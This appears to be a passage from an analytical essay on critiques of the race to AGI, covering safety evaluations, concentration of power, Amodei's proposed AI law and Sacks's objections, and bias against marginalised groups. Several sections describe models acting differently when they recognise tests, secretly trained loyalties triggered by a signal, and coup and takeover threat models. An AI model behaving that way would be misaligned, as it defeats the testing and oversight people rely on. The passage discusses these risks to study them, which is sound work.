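Disagreement about the meaning of AGI caused none of them. The closest case is the threshold for automated research, which Anthropic revised in the same *Risk Report*. People could disagree about that threshold because of the company's wording, the thin evidence, or both. That dispute is about a named capability rather than the meaning of AGI.

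The critics were right about unstated uses, and the October cases are good evidence for this. They were also right about construct validity, which Blili-Hamelin and colleagues discuss at length. It mattered even for tests of a single, clearly described hazard. AISI's monitor had one job, to catch harmful actions, and the test of it was still unreliable, so safety researchers can't answer the criticism by pointing out that they test named capabilities.

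Evaluation awareness weakens behavioural tests more than any other failure. People who worry about powerful AI predicted it, but the critics' case does not rest on it. Gebru and Torres treat the model like an electronic component without a datasheet, but a language model, unlike a resistor, may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested.

The critics' remedy could help even here. A hospital that has written down one use for a model can test it on real requests from its own records, mixed in with the day's work. The model would have few clues for telling the two apart, because both are real requests. This works for questions about drug doses but not for catastrophes, because nobody has records of genuine requests to attack a power grid, and testers have to invent them.

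## Whether the pursuit of AGI concentrates power

The companies that built the most capable models of 2026 mostly set the pass marks for their own safety tests. Critics of the race to AGI see this as part of a larger problem. They argue that the race gives a few companies enormous wealth and influence, and that the companies use talk of safety to justify both.

### Safety as a source of authority

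Gebru and Torres object to companies that pursue AGI while describing themselves as "AI safety" organisations protecting humanity's future. In a passage that Jaiswal quotes, they accuse such companies of "creating unsafe products, centralizing power, and evading accountability". They also think that describing AI systems as if they were people helps companies avoid blame. Saying that a chatbot "decided" to give dangerous advice, for example, makes it easy to forget that a company chose to release it.

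The charge can be true even if no one is lying. A chief executive may sincerely fear a disaster and warn the government about it. Officials, who know less about the models, may then ask that executive how to write the rules. The company gains influence whether or not the warning is sincere, so evidence that its leaders are sincere does little to answer the critics.

### Who sets the pass mark

In April 2025, Khlaaf and Myers West argued in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that AI companies have taken over a decision that belongs to the public. They start with Chauncey Starr, a Manhattan Project engineer who later developed some of the first methods for analysing nuclear risk. Starr separated the experts' job of estimating how likely a technology is to kill people from society's job of deciding, through its representatives and regulators, how much of that risk to accept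 (the risk threshold). He considered it a sign of an autocratic society if the experts did both jobs.

Starr's figures for nuclear power show how much depends on the second job. He suggested an upper limit of one death a year per 10,000 people, about the risk of everyday life, and a design target of one per 100 million. If 300 million people faced the risk, the limit would allow 30,000 deaths a year and the target three. An industry that caused 300 deaths a year would be well within the limit but far above the target. No test of a reactor could settle which standard to apply.

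AI companies mostly set their own safety standards and judge their own systems against them. OpenAI decided what counted as "many" well-protected systems when it classified Astra, and Anthropic revised its threshold for automated research in the same report that argued its risk was low. Khlaaf and Myers West also object to a Google DeepMind framework in which a safety case helps to determine the target for safeguards. In traditional engineering, the target is set first, and the safety case has to show that the system meets it. If the safety case helps to set the target, a company could choose a target to suit its model's results.

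Industrial engineers express such targets as numbers. Emergency shutdown systems, for example, have four standard grades. The lowest allows at most one failure in every 10 times the system has to act, and the highest allows at most one in 10,000. By the same calculation as for the questions about drug doses, 29 tests without a failure would show with 95% confidence that a system meets the lowest grade, but the highest would take about 30,000. Whoever chooses the grade therefore chooses how much testing is enough. Khlaaf and Myers West complain that companies give no such number when they claim their models won't "cause large-scale catastrophe".

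They worry most about armed forces and critical infrastructure, which already have strict standards. If an army accepts a general model because the model did well on tests of broad capability, the army has replaced a strict standard with a loose one. They report that the Israeli military used an algorithm that estimated how many civilians were in an area from mobile-phone data, without allowing for phones that were switched off or for children who had none. They also fear that low military standards will spread to policing and energy, because military and civilian safety standards influence each other.

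These examples are good evidence that armed forces use AI without adequate testing, but weaker evidence that the vocabulary of AI safety is responsible. Governments that want a military advantage might have done the same even if nobody had ever mentioned alignment. Khlaaf and Myers West quote a speech in which the American vice-president, JD Vance, dismisses "hand-wringing about safety". They think he could say this because AI companies had already detached the word "safety" from its older meaning of dependable machinery, but he may simply have wanted fewer rules.

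Khlaaf and Myers West's argument about safety thresholds doesn't depend on anyone's motives. They want legislatures, courts and civil society to agree on how many deaths from AI are acceptable, and for whom. Starr could compare reactors with familiar dangers, but setting a threshold for AI is harder because there is no record of AI catastrophes from which to estimate a rate. They admit that agreement can take years or decades. Until then, companies will keep setting their own thresholds unless governments adopt temporary ones.

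### How an undefined machine can bring power

The critics argue that the pursuit of AGI concentrates power, not that a finished machine does. This is consistent with their claim that AGI is too vague to test. A company trying to build AGI raises money, buys chips, collects data and hires researchers, and it has all of these whether or not it ever succeeds.

The vagueness of AGI can even help a company attract investors, who can buy its shares without being able to test whether it is close to AGI. A company selling a translation program can expect to earn no more than people spend on translation, but AGI could in principle do almost any paid work. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic boasted of a potential market of $30 trillion while preparing to sell its shares to the public. That is roughly the yearly output of the United States.

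Many industries with high costs, such as airliner and advanced chip manufacturing, end up with a few large companies without anyone pursuing AGI. Generality adds to this concentration because a lead in one product carries over to others. The company with the best general model can compete with translators, programmers and law firms at once, whether or not it uses the word AGI.

### Money, computing and open models

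Most competitors can't afford to spend as much as the leading companies. Reuters reported in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (November 2026) that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue over $300 billion of bonds that year. Borrowing on this scale helps them stay ahead, but it also makes them dependent on lenders. They could lose much of their lead if AI doesn't earn the profits they expect.

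Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accepts part of the critics' charge. He said in August that AI naturally tends to concentrate economic power because training and running powerful models takes so much computing (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks accuses Anthropic's Dario Amodei*), but he denied that only one or a few companies would survive. Anthropic was then on course for $65 billion in annual revenue.

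Open-weight models are the best evidence against the charge that pursuing AGI concentrates power. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone with suitable computers can run and modify the model. The best open-weight models trail the leading closed models by months. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, pointed out in July that two American startups, Cursor and Thinking Machines, had each trained an open Chinese model, Kimi K2.5, further on their own data. *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026) reports his view that companies can do this without sending any data to China.

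Amodei replies that open models only partly solve the problem, since they still need computing power to train and run. The startups also depend on somebody else to keep giving models away. A lag of a few months matters more when progress is fast. If the length of task a model can finish doubles every 3.6 months, as METR estimates, a model six months behind can finish tasks only about a third as long. A software startup can tolerate that gap, but a government whose rival has the better hacking model might not be able to.

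The evidence supports a limited version of the claim that the pursuit of AGI concentrates power. Only a handful of companies can afford to build the most capable models, and their revenue and access to credit give them influence that few other organisations have. But they compete fiercely with each other, and most of what they can do becomes available to others fairly soon.

### What safety researchers fear

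Many safety researchers agree that AI could concentrate power, and some consider this among its worst dangers. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, wrote in *Implications of Artificial General Intelligence on National and International Security* that control of AI was already "extraordinarily concentrated". He expects the danger to become acute with superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. Whoever controlled the first such system might use cyberattacks, political influence or military force to stop anyone else from building one. He argues that democracy works because no one person can easily defeat a majority who can communicate and organise, and that superintelligence might change this.

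Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025) describe one version of this danger in *AI-Enabled Coups*. Someone who wants to seize power illegally today needs soldiers, police and officials to cooperate, and coups often fail because they refuse. AI that could do their work would remove the need for their cooperation. The danger is greater if the AI obeys one leader, if someone has secretly trained it to be loyal to them, or if a small group has exclusive access to the most capable models. The plotters might be a head of state, military officers or the managers of an AI company.

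A hidden loyalty would be very hard to find by testing, because the model could behave perfectly in every test and change only when it received a particular signal. Investigators would also need to inspect how the company trained it. This gives safety researchers their own reason to distrust what companies say about their models.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that people could lose influence over their institutions without anyone plotting it. Governments and businesses serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, customers and soldiers. If AI takes over these roles, institutions will have less reason to care what people want. Each step could be voluntary and profitable. A city might replace its clerks, then its planners, and later find that residents no longer had any practical way to influence its decisions. Competition wouldn't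 prevent this and might speed it up, since a company that kept its human staff could lose business to one that replaced them.

| Who is worried | How power shifts | When | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gebru and Torres; Khlaaf and Myers West | Companies gain money, and authority over what counts as safe | Already | Build systems for defined uses; let public bodies set risk thresholds |
| Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar | A small group uses AI in place of the people who could refuse to help it | Once AI can do those people's work | Train AI not to help with coups; look for hidden loyalties; share access |
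| Kulveit and colleagues | Institutions stop needing people | Gradually, as AI replaces them | Measure human influence and protect it |
| Bengio | Whoever controls the first superintelligence overpowers everyone else | After AGI | Treaties, and non-profit laboratories that several countries govern |

The critics would say that the last three rows draw attention away from companies that are powerful now. Bengio could answer that the dangers are connected, because the companies' present lead determines who would control a later system. He also agrees with Khlaaf and Myers West about arms races, and warns that racing to build AGI before an adversary does could greatly increase the threats to democracy.

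The two groups disagree more sharply about secrecy and access. Shah and colleagues would restrict a dangerous model to vetted users, but the company would then decide who may use the model and could still use it itself. This is now a practical problem. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic believe their companies can no longer safely release their most powerful internal models. If they are right, a safety test that ends in a decision not to release a model leaves a few hundred people with a tool that nobody else has. This is the kind of exclusive access that concerns Davidson and colleagues, but releasing the model could be worse. One way to reduce both dangers is to let outsiders see what the company does with the model.

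### Amodei's proposed law

The argument about safety and power became a public dispute in the autumn of 2026. Amodei called on AI companies in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, to slow down improving their models so that safety work could keep up. Sam Altman agreed within hours, and Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk supported the idea. The companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September, but in early December VandeHei and Allen reported that there were still no new laws and no real enforcement.

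Karpf agreed with Amodei that commercial racing makes AI more dangerous, but he objected to letting the people who were racing set the pace, and noted that Anthropic was winning. By November Amodei was making a similar point. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that he wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". One careless company would be enough to endanger the public. Amodei's essay of 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, sets out five principles for a law.

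1. Companies would assess the risks whenever they begin to train a frontier model or use one internally, and would report serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed testers would test each frontier model, and the government could block its training or release.
3. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly the access of employees.
4. A model much stronger than its predecessors would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before it could help to build the next one.
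5. The law would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the whole industry.

Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", in which a company gets the government to adopt rules that protect it from competitors. Risk assessments and tests, he wrote, are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", especially if they sell only one family of models. Smaller companies that adapt many models for particular customers would have to pay repeatedly. He had already mocked the idea in August as "a DMV for AI", after the offices that license American drivers. He predicted long queues for approval and an advantage for China.

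Amodei had answered in August that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow the leading companies and help smaller ones. Many of the rules it has supported exempt companies whose revenue or training spending falls below a set level, or apply only to the most advanced models.

### Where the line falls

Fixed costs support Sacks's argument if the law covers small companies. If compliance cost $10 million a year, it would take 0.015% of $65 billion in revenue but half the revenue of a startup with $20 million. The startup would pay nothing if the law exempted it, so the dispute depends heavily on which companies the law covers.

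In October Sacks complained that a draft bill, which he said Anthropic had written, set its threshold at 10²⁵ operations of training. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he wrote that some of the bill's ideas might be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. For example, a startup that uses 10²⁴ operations now and doubles that every year will cross the threshold in a little over three years, even though the leaders will also be using more by then.

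Sacks put the leading models at about 10²⁷ operations, a hundred times the proposed threshold, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. But by Kaplan's figures for the Claude models, raising the threshold to that level would exempt most of the 2026 models made by the company Sacks accuses of rigging the rules. A threshold that combined capability with revenue would address his complaint better, because it could cover an efficiently trained frontier model without covering a small startup.

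Exempting small companies also has a drawback. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates worry about smaller models too, especially those that anyone can download and strip of safeguards.

The five principles would also affect competition in different ways. The 60- to 90-day wait applies only to models that are much stronger than earlier ones, so it would mostly delay the leaders and give their rivals time to catch up. A company that only wanted to protect its lead would have little reason to ask for that. Anthropic has imposed a shorter wait of 14 days on itself. There is more reason to suspect self-interest in a limit on the pace of the whole industry, because capping how fast every company may improve would keep the leader ahead.

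Letting the government block a model would take control away from the companies, which is hard to reconcile with the view that safety talk serves only them. But officials would gain that control and could use it to punish a company the government disliked, so Amodei wants a defined procedure for such decisions. Sacks has a more fundamental objection to centralizing AI. He wrote that Amodei thinks frontier AI is "too powerful to distribute", while "we believe it is too powerful to centralize".

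Kahn replies that regulation and competition often coexist. San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants, even though they have to follow food-safety rules that are easier for big chains to meet. The comparison is imperfect because a restaurant is cheap to open. But for a company that already needs billions of dollars' worth of chips, the cost of testing is a minor obstacle. Kahn adds that some of China's AI rules are stricter than America's, including those on labelling AI-generated content.

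### Paying for strict tests

*Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks would rely on product liability instead. A company would not need advance approval, but would have to compensate people its products harmed. This avoids defining AGI or a frontier model, because a court can look at a particular system and a particular injury. Liability gives companies good reason to prevent harms such as wrong drug doses, but would do much less to prevent a disaster so large that no company could pay for the damage. Large companies can also afford lawsuits and insurance more easily than small ones.

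Sacks and the critics of AGI make similar accusations against AI companies but want nearly opposite remedies. Gebru demands proof of testing before sale, and Khlaaf demands a separate assessment of each use. Both requirements would impose the kind of fixed cost that Sacks says will drive out startups. If pharmacists need 1,000 hours to check a model's answers about drug doses, Anthropic can easily pay for them, but a small company with a better model might never reach the market.

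Governments could avoid much of this by paying for the tests, or by charging companies in proportion to their revenue. A public laboratory could keep the dose questions secret, employ the pharmacists and test any company's model against the same pass mark. The startup would then only have to show that its model was safe enough for the clinic, and neither it nor Anthropic would decide what "safe enough" meant.

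## Whether the pursuit of AGI harms marginalised groups

A model could be safe enough for a clinic's average patient and still be dangerous for the few who speak Tigrinya. Gebru and Torres think the race to build AGI causes many such harms, mostly to people who already have little power. They argue that general systems already hurt these people, and that talk of AI catastrophe draws attention away from them. They also argue that the goal of AGI descends from eugenics, the attempt to improve the human race by controlling who has children. Each claim needs its own evidence, because a goal with an ugly history could still lead to harmless products, and biased products could also come from companies with no interest in AGI.

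### Biased output

Some of the best-known evidence of bias in AI comes from Gebru's own research. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial programs that guessed people's gender from photographs, using portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The programs misclassified darker-skinned women up to 34.7% of the time, but lighter-skinned men at most 0.8% of the time.

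These programs each did one narrow job. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) examined another such program, which American hospitals used to select patients for extra care. It predicted the cost of each patient's treatment and used that as a measure of illness. But the health system had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the program made Black patients look healthier than they were. Correcting this would have raised the share of selected patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%.

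These programs had a clear purpose but still did harm, like the Facebook translation that led to a Palestinian man's arrest. Their purpose did make their errors easier to find.

General language models can have biases that a test using only direct questions would miss. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) gave models statements in African American English and in standard American English, without mentioning anyone's race. They asked the models to choose a sentence for an imaginary murderer who had made the statement. The models sentenced 27.7% of the speakers of African American English to death, compared with 22.8% of the speakers of standard American English. When the researchers asked directly about Black people, the answers were much more favourable. The models dated from 2019 to 2023, and testers would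 have to repeat the experiment to learn how models behave in 2026.

*Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) cites all three studies as evidence that AI systems harm Black people. The studies don't show that the pursuit of generality causes the bias. Language models learn from what people have written, and a program built only to screen job applicants could learn the same prejudice from the same text.

But generality can make the bias spread further. Suppose five employers use five different screening programs, and each wrongly rejects a good candidate 10% of the time. If the programs err independently, the chance that all five reject the same candidate is 1 in 100,000 (0.1⁵). If the employers all use one general model that judges the candidate the same way each time, the chance is 1 in 10. A narrow program could also dominate its market, but a general model can spread the same bias across hiring, lending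 and essay marking at once.

### Data work and energy

Gebru and Torres also object to how companies treat the people who prepare their data. Perrigo (2023) reported in TIME's *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* that Sama, a contractor, paid workers in Kenya about $1.32 to $2 an hour to label text for OpenAI. Some of the text described child abuse, murder and torture. OpenAI used the labels to train a filter that helped keep such material out of ChatGPT.

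People who moderated Facebook posts for the same contractor had also described low pay and disturbing work, so these conditions are not peculiar to AGI. But a chatbot that will discuss anything needs safeguards against every kind of vile text, whereas nobody has to read about torture to build a program that examines X-rays. Building general systems therefore creates some of the disturbing work, while the pay depends on the companies and on labour law.

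High energy use is the clearest drawback of generality itself. *Power Hungry Processing* (Luccioni, Jernite and Strubell, 2024) measured the energy that 88 models used on ten kinds of task. General models that generate text or images used far more energy than specialised models did for the same task, even when the models were of similar size. A clinic that uses a large chatbot to sort letters into two piles, for example, is using more electricity than it needs to.

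Gebru and Torres go further, arguing that the environmental damage falls disproportionately on marginalised groups. Jaiswal reports that they also say the race to build AGI uses up resources those groups need. To confirm this, researchers would need to know where the power stations and data centres are, who lives near them and who gets the benefits, as well as how much energy each request uses.

### Seven movements and eugenics

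The claim about eugenics concerns why people want AGI. While writing about this, Gebru and Torres kept listing the same overlapping groups, so they invented the acronym TESCREAL. In Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, a public conversation between the two, Torres gives the philosopher Nick Bostrom as an example of the overlap. Bostrom is a transhumanist who took part in the extropian movement, helped to found longtermism and has close ties to rationalists and effective altruists.

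| Movement | Central idea |
|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to radically enhance their bodies and minds |
| Extropianism | An organised form of transhumanism that grew in the early 1990s |
| Singularitarianism | AI will improve itself until it is far more intelligent than people |
| Cosmism | Intelligent beings should spread through space and re-engineer the universe |
| Rationalism | People can learn to reason better and hold truer beliefs |
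| Effective altruism | People should use reason and evidence to do as much good as possible |
| Longtermism | Effects on the distant future are among the most important considerations in ethics |

Gebru and Torres distinguish two waves of eugenics. First-wave eugenicists encouraged some people to have children and prevented others from doing so, hoping to change the population over many generations. Supporters of the second wave hope to use genetic engineering and other technology to improve people within one generation. Torres says first-wave eugenicists developed transhumanism by asking why they should stop at perfecting humanity when they could create something better.

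Jaiswal lists four properties that Gebru and Torres say the seven movements share.

1. They have common origins and members. All are closely connected to transhumanism, and through it to first-wave eugenics. Many people, including Sam Altman and Elon Musk, fit several of the categories.
2. They have beliefs about the end of the world that resemble a religion's. AGI will bring either paradise or extinction, and the same people often predict both.
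3. They share discriminatory attitudes. Gebru and Torres quote offensive statements by leading figures, and point to their interest in IQ and their support for Charles Murray, a writer whose work on race and intelligence they consider racist.
4. They have great influence, especially in the technology industry. Billionaires sympathetic to them have given tens of billions of dollars, which Gebru and Torres think has motivated much of the research on AGI.

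Gebru was surprised by how direct the connection was. Ben Goertzel, who helped title a 2007 book "Artificial General Intelligence", also wrote a cosmist manifesto. Gebru told Truthdig that Goertzel wants AGI to create beings that are no longer human.

This is good evidence about Goertzel's motives, but weaker evidence about the field's. Mark Gubrud had used the term "artificial general intelligence" ten years earlier in an article about military technology. Gebru and Torres accept that many people who work on AGI don't share these beliefs, and argue that the beliefs drive the race anyway. That may well be true of the early years, when few investors expected general AI to make money. By 2026 a company could want to build AGI simply because it might do a large share of the world's paid work.

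### The replies

In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, an article for a magazine with ties to effective altruism, Ozy Brennan accepts part of this picture. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research indefinitely because he expects AI to kill everyone. The investor Marc Andreessen thinks people who delay AI are responsible for deaths it could have prevented. Yet both assume that human minds aren't unique and that AI will largely determine the future. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who agree that voters should choose their leaders but disagree about almost everything else. A label for the shared assumptions can help outsiders follow the argument.

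Brennan objects that Torres infers a single ideology from shared assumptions, as if anyone who believed one of the seven ideas believed them all. An effective altruist may worry about AI without wanting to enhance people or settle space. James Hughes, who runs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, and Eli Sennesh, a researcher at Vanderbilt University, are harsher in *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL*, where they argue that the label joins philosophies that contradict each other. They returned to the subject in Bungacast's *Are we living in fast times?* (2025).

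Disagreement within the group doesn't refute Gebru and Torres's claim about influence. People who fear AGI and people who long for it may both fund its development, if those who fear it think their own company would be more careful. But the disagreement does make "TESCREAL" a poor guide to what any one person wants, since Yudkowsky and Andreessen would write opposite laws about AI.

Brennan also questions whether the movements sacrifice living people to future ones. Large effective altruist funders support charities that help each group, and some people who work on preventing pandemics donate part of their salary for malaria nets. In Brennan's view, the real dispute is over facts, because someone who thinks AI may cause extinction within 30 years will worry about it more than about climate change, whatever their philosophy.

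Torres has called for slowing or completely halting technological innovation. Brennan points out that this could badly hurt a marginalised group, because many disabled people depend on ventilators, cheap medicines and other products of innovation. Brennan acknowledges that Torres may mean only the most dangerous technologies.

Even if Gebru and Torres have the history right, an idea's origin doesn't show that it is false or harmful. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also developed the idea of correlation, and Ronald Fisher, another eugenicist, popularised the 5% significance level. Researchers use both to expose racial bias in software. *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, a post on an effective altruism forum, traces the critics' own arguments to theological debates of the early and mid-twentieth century, but that origin doesn't refute those arguments either.

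### Attitudes in the present

The critics' claim about discriminatory attitudes doesn't depend on where the attitudes came from. Torres, who belonged to the longtermist movement for years, told Truthdig that racism, sexism and contempt for disabled people "sort of pop up everywhere" once one starts looking. Brennan says little about this evidence and focuses on whether the movements' philosophy is dangerous.

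Gebru and Torres write that such views are pervasive, but a collection of quotations can show only that some influential people hold them. People who look for offensive statements will find them in any large group. A fair test would be to ask the same questions of a random sample of AGI researchers and a sample of other engineers.

It is also hard to show that these attitudes affect what the systems do. The companies in the face-analysis study sold a narrow product, and unrepresentative photographs are enough to explain the errors. Attitudes are more likely to matter when a company decides what to check. A team that has never thought about African American English won't test how a system handles it, and managers who consider bias a minor issue won't fund the test.

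The interest in IQ also affects how AGI is defined. Hendrycks and colleagues based their definition on a theory that came from a century of human intelligence tests. This doesn't make the definition eugenic, but people have long disputed whether those tests measure the same thing in different cultures, so it is reasonable to ask whose abilities the definition's "well-educated adult" represents.

### Whether talk of catastrophe distracts the public

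In 2023 a *Nature* editorial urged readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", as *Big bang, low bar* recounts. According to *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023), some critics think wealthy people fear extinction because it is one of the few AI harms that would reach them. Silva quotes Max Tegmark, a founder of the Future of Life Institute, as saying that once we are all extinct, other issues "cease to even matter".

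In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether talk of existential risk from AI distracts the public from its immediate harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 in Britain and the rest in the United States. One group read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Other groups read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants in the first experiment then rated what AI could do. Those in the second rated how likely various outcomes were and how much they would matter, and those in the third did both.

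The headlines about extinction made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but didn't consistently reduce their concern about immediate harms.

| Effect of the extinction headlines on views of immediate harms | First result | When repeated in the third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12, not significant |
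| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | +0.36, not significant | +0.07, not significant |
| Impact if they happen (1 to 10) | −0.42, just short of significant | +0.11, not significant |

The table reports whether each result was significant after correcting for the number of tests. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and at the usual 5% level about three or four would look significant by chance. The drop of 0.42 is the only real hint of distraction. Its corrected P value was 0.051, just above the 0.05 limit, but the drop disappeared in the third and largest experiment.

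In all groups, people thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) found a similar pattern when it tested campaign messages on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise the public, and messages about extinction ranked last in every demographic group.

These results are good evidence against the idea that a few alarming headlines make people forget about bias. They are much weaker evidence about the effects of years of news coverage, and they don't measure how institutions spend money. Work on extinction risk could still draw funding away from work on biased hiring even if readers worry about both, because the same grant can't go to two laboratories. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise notes that the experiments leave open what happens to funding, expertise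 and regulators' attention.

### Whether it distracts institutions

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) found the claim about institutions largely unsupported. One of its authors works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. The paper divides the claim into four supposed effects of talk about extinction: more investment in AI, more influence for technology executives, companies steering public debate towards the future, and politicians steering laws the same way.

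Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but Swoboda and colleagues think ChatGPT explains both the investment and the fear. On laws, they cite President Biden's order on AI, which covered bias, fraud and lost jobs, and California's governor, who signed bills against deepfakes but vetoed one about catastrophes.

That evidence is now dated. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and California later passed SB 53, which is mainly about catastrophic risk. Neither event proves that concern about catastrophe distracts from other harms, since the order also dealt with dangerous capabilities, and a state can pass several laws. Swoboda and colleagues accept that some trade-offs are real. For instance, cleaning biased text out of a dataset may do little to prevent a catastrophe, so a team with one budget has to choose between the two goals.

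Published research shows more directly where effort goes. Silva used a language model to sort 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences between 2020 and 2025, based on their titles and abstracts. The share about AI safety rose from 0.5% to 6.4%, overtaking the share about AI ethics. Of the 2,182 safety papers, eight mentioned race and none named Black communities. Only 11% mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of ethics papers.

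The definitions partly explain the contrast. Silva's model had to put each paper in a single category, and only the definition of ethics included discrimination. A paper mainly about racial bias would count as ethics even if its authors considered it safety research. Silva calls the definitions the main design decision and chose them to reflect how institutions now use the word "safety". The growth of safety research also doesn't show that ethics research shrank, because the conferences published nearly three times as many papers in 2025 as in 2020.

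Silva's figures show that research on race is isolated. Three ethics conferences published 55% of the 254 papers that focused on race. Such papers made up about 8% of all papers at those conferences, compared with roughly 1 in 600 at the other seven. An engineer who follows only the large technical conferences will hardly ever come across the subject.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, describe a much broader field. They reviewed 383 papers, mostly peer-reviewed, and sorted them by eight types of risk. The most common was poor performance on noisy or unusual data, and the least common was undesirable behaviour, the category that included work on extinction. They conclude that AI safety extends ordinary engineering safety and shouldn't be equated with fear of superintelligence.

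The two reviews describe the field differently partly because they count different things. Silva put the robustness of narrow systems in a separate category, while Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched for words such as "safe" and "robust". Their search also ended in November 2023 and left out most preprints and online forums, where much of the work on catastrophe appears. A broad field can still neglect particular people, since a program that works well on blurred photographs may work badly on photographs of people with dark skin.

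Company policy best supports the critics' charge. Silva reports that most leading developers' safety frameworks set thresholds for weapons, hacking and loss of control, but none for unequal performance across racial groups. Under most of these frameworks, a model could therefore fail badly for one group without crossing any threshold. Exceptions include Nvidia's framework, which covers "unlawful discrimination at scale" and requires an ethics committee to review it, and Cohere's, which covers discriminatory results in ordinary use. This doesn't prove that fear of catastrophe displaced concern about discrimination, since companies may test for discrimination under other policies.

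### Reporting results by group

An average can hide such a failure even when testers look at ordinary use. One of the three face-analysis programs was wrong about 12% of the time overall, but 34.7% of the time for darker-skinned women. The clinic with Tigrinya-speaking patients could have the same problem. Suppose 95% of its questions about drug doses are in English and 5% in Tigrinya, and the clinic accepts a failure rate of up to 1%.

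| Language | Share of questions | Failure rate | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 95% | 0.1% | 0.095% |
| Tigrinya | 5% | 10% | 0.5% |
| **All questions** | **100%** | | **0.595%** |

The model passes the test, although it gives one Tigrinya speaker in ten a wrong dose. The average is correct, and the test matches the clinic's operational profile exactly. The problem is that the pass mark applies only to the total. The model would fail if it had to pass separately for each language.

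Separate pass marks require more tests. By the same calculation as before, if a model answered 299 questions without a failure, testers could claim with 95% confidence that it fails on less than 1% of questions. But a random sample of 299 would contain only about 15 questions in Tigrinya. If the model answered all 15 correctly, testers could conclude only that it fails on fewer than about 18% of Tigrinya questions. A random sample would need about 6,000 questions to include 299 in Tigrinya, so testers would have to collect those deliberately.

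Groups also overlap. The face-analysis programs did worst on darker-skinned women, and separate figures for skin colour and gender would have understated how badly. Khlaaf's list of 19 protected characteristics gives 171 possible pairs, and testing each pair with 299 questions would take over 51,000 questions.

Testing a system on different groups is manageable when the system has a stated use. A clinic, for example, knows which languages its patients speak and which of their traits affect a dose. The developer of a general chatbot doesn't know this about every customer, but it can still publish separate results for the main languages and dialects so that buyers can see which groups it has tested.

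Those results should include refusals as well as mistakes. A company could reduce its failure rate in Tigrinya to zero by blocking every question in the language. That would prevent wrong doses, but the clinic would still need an interpreter.
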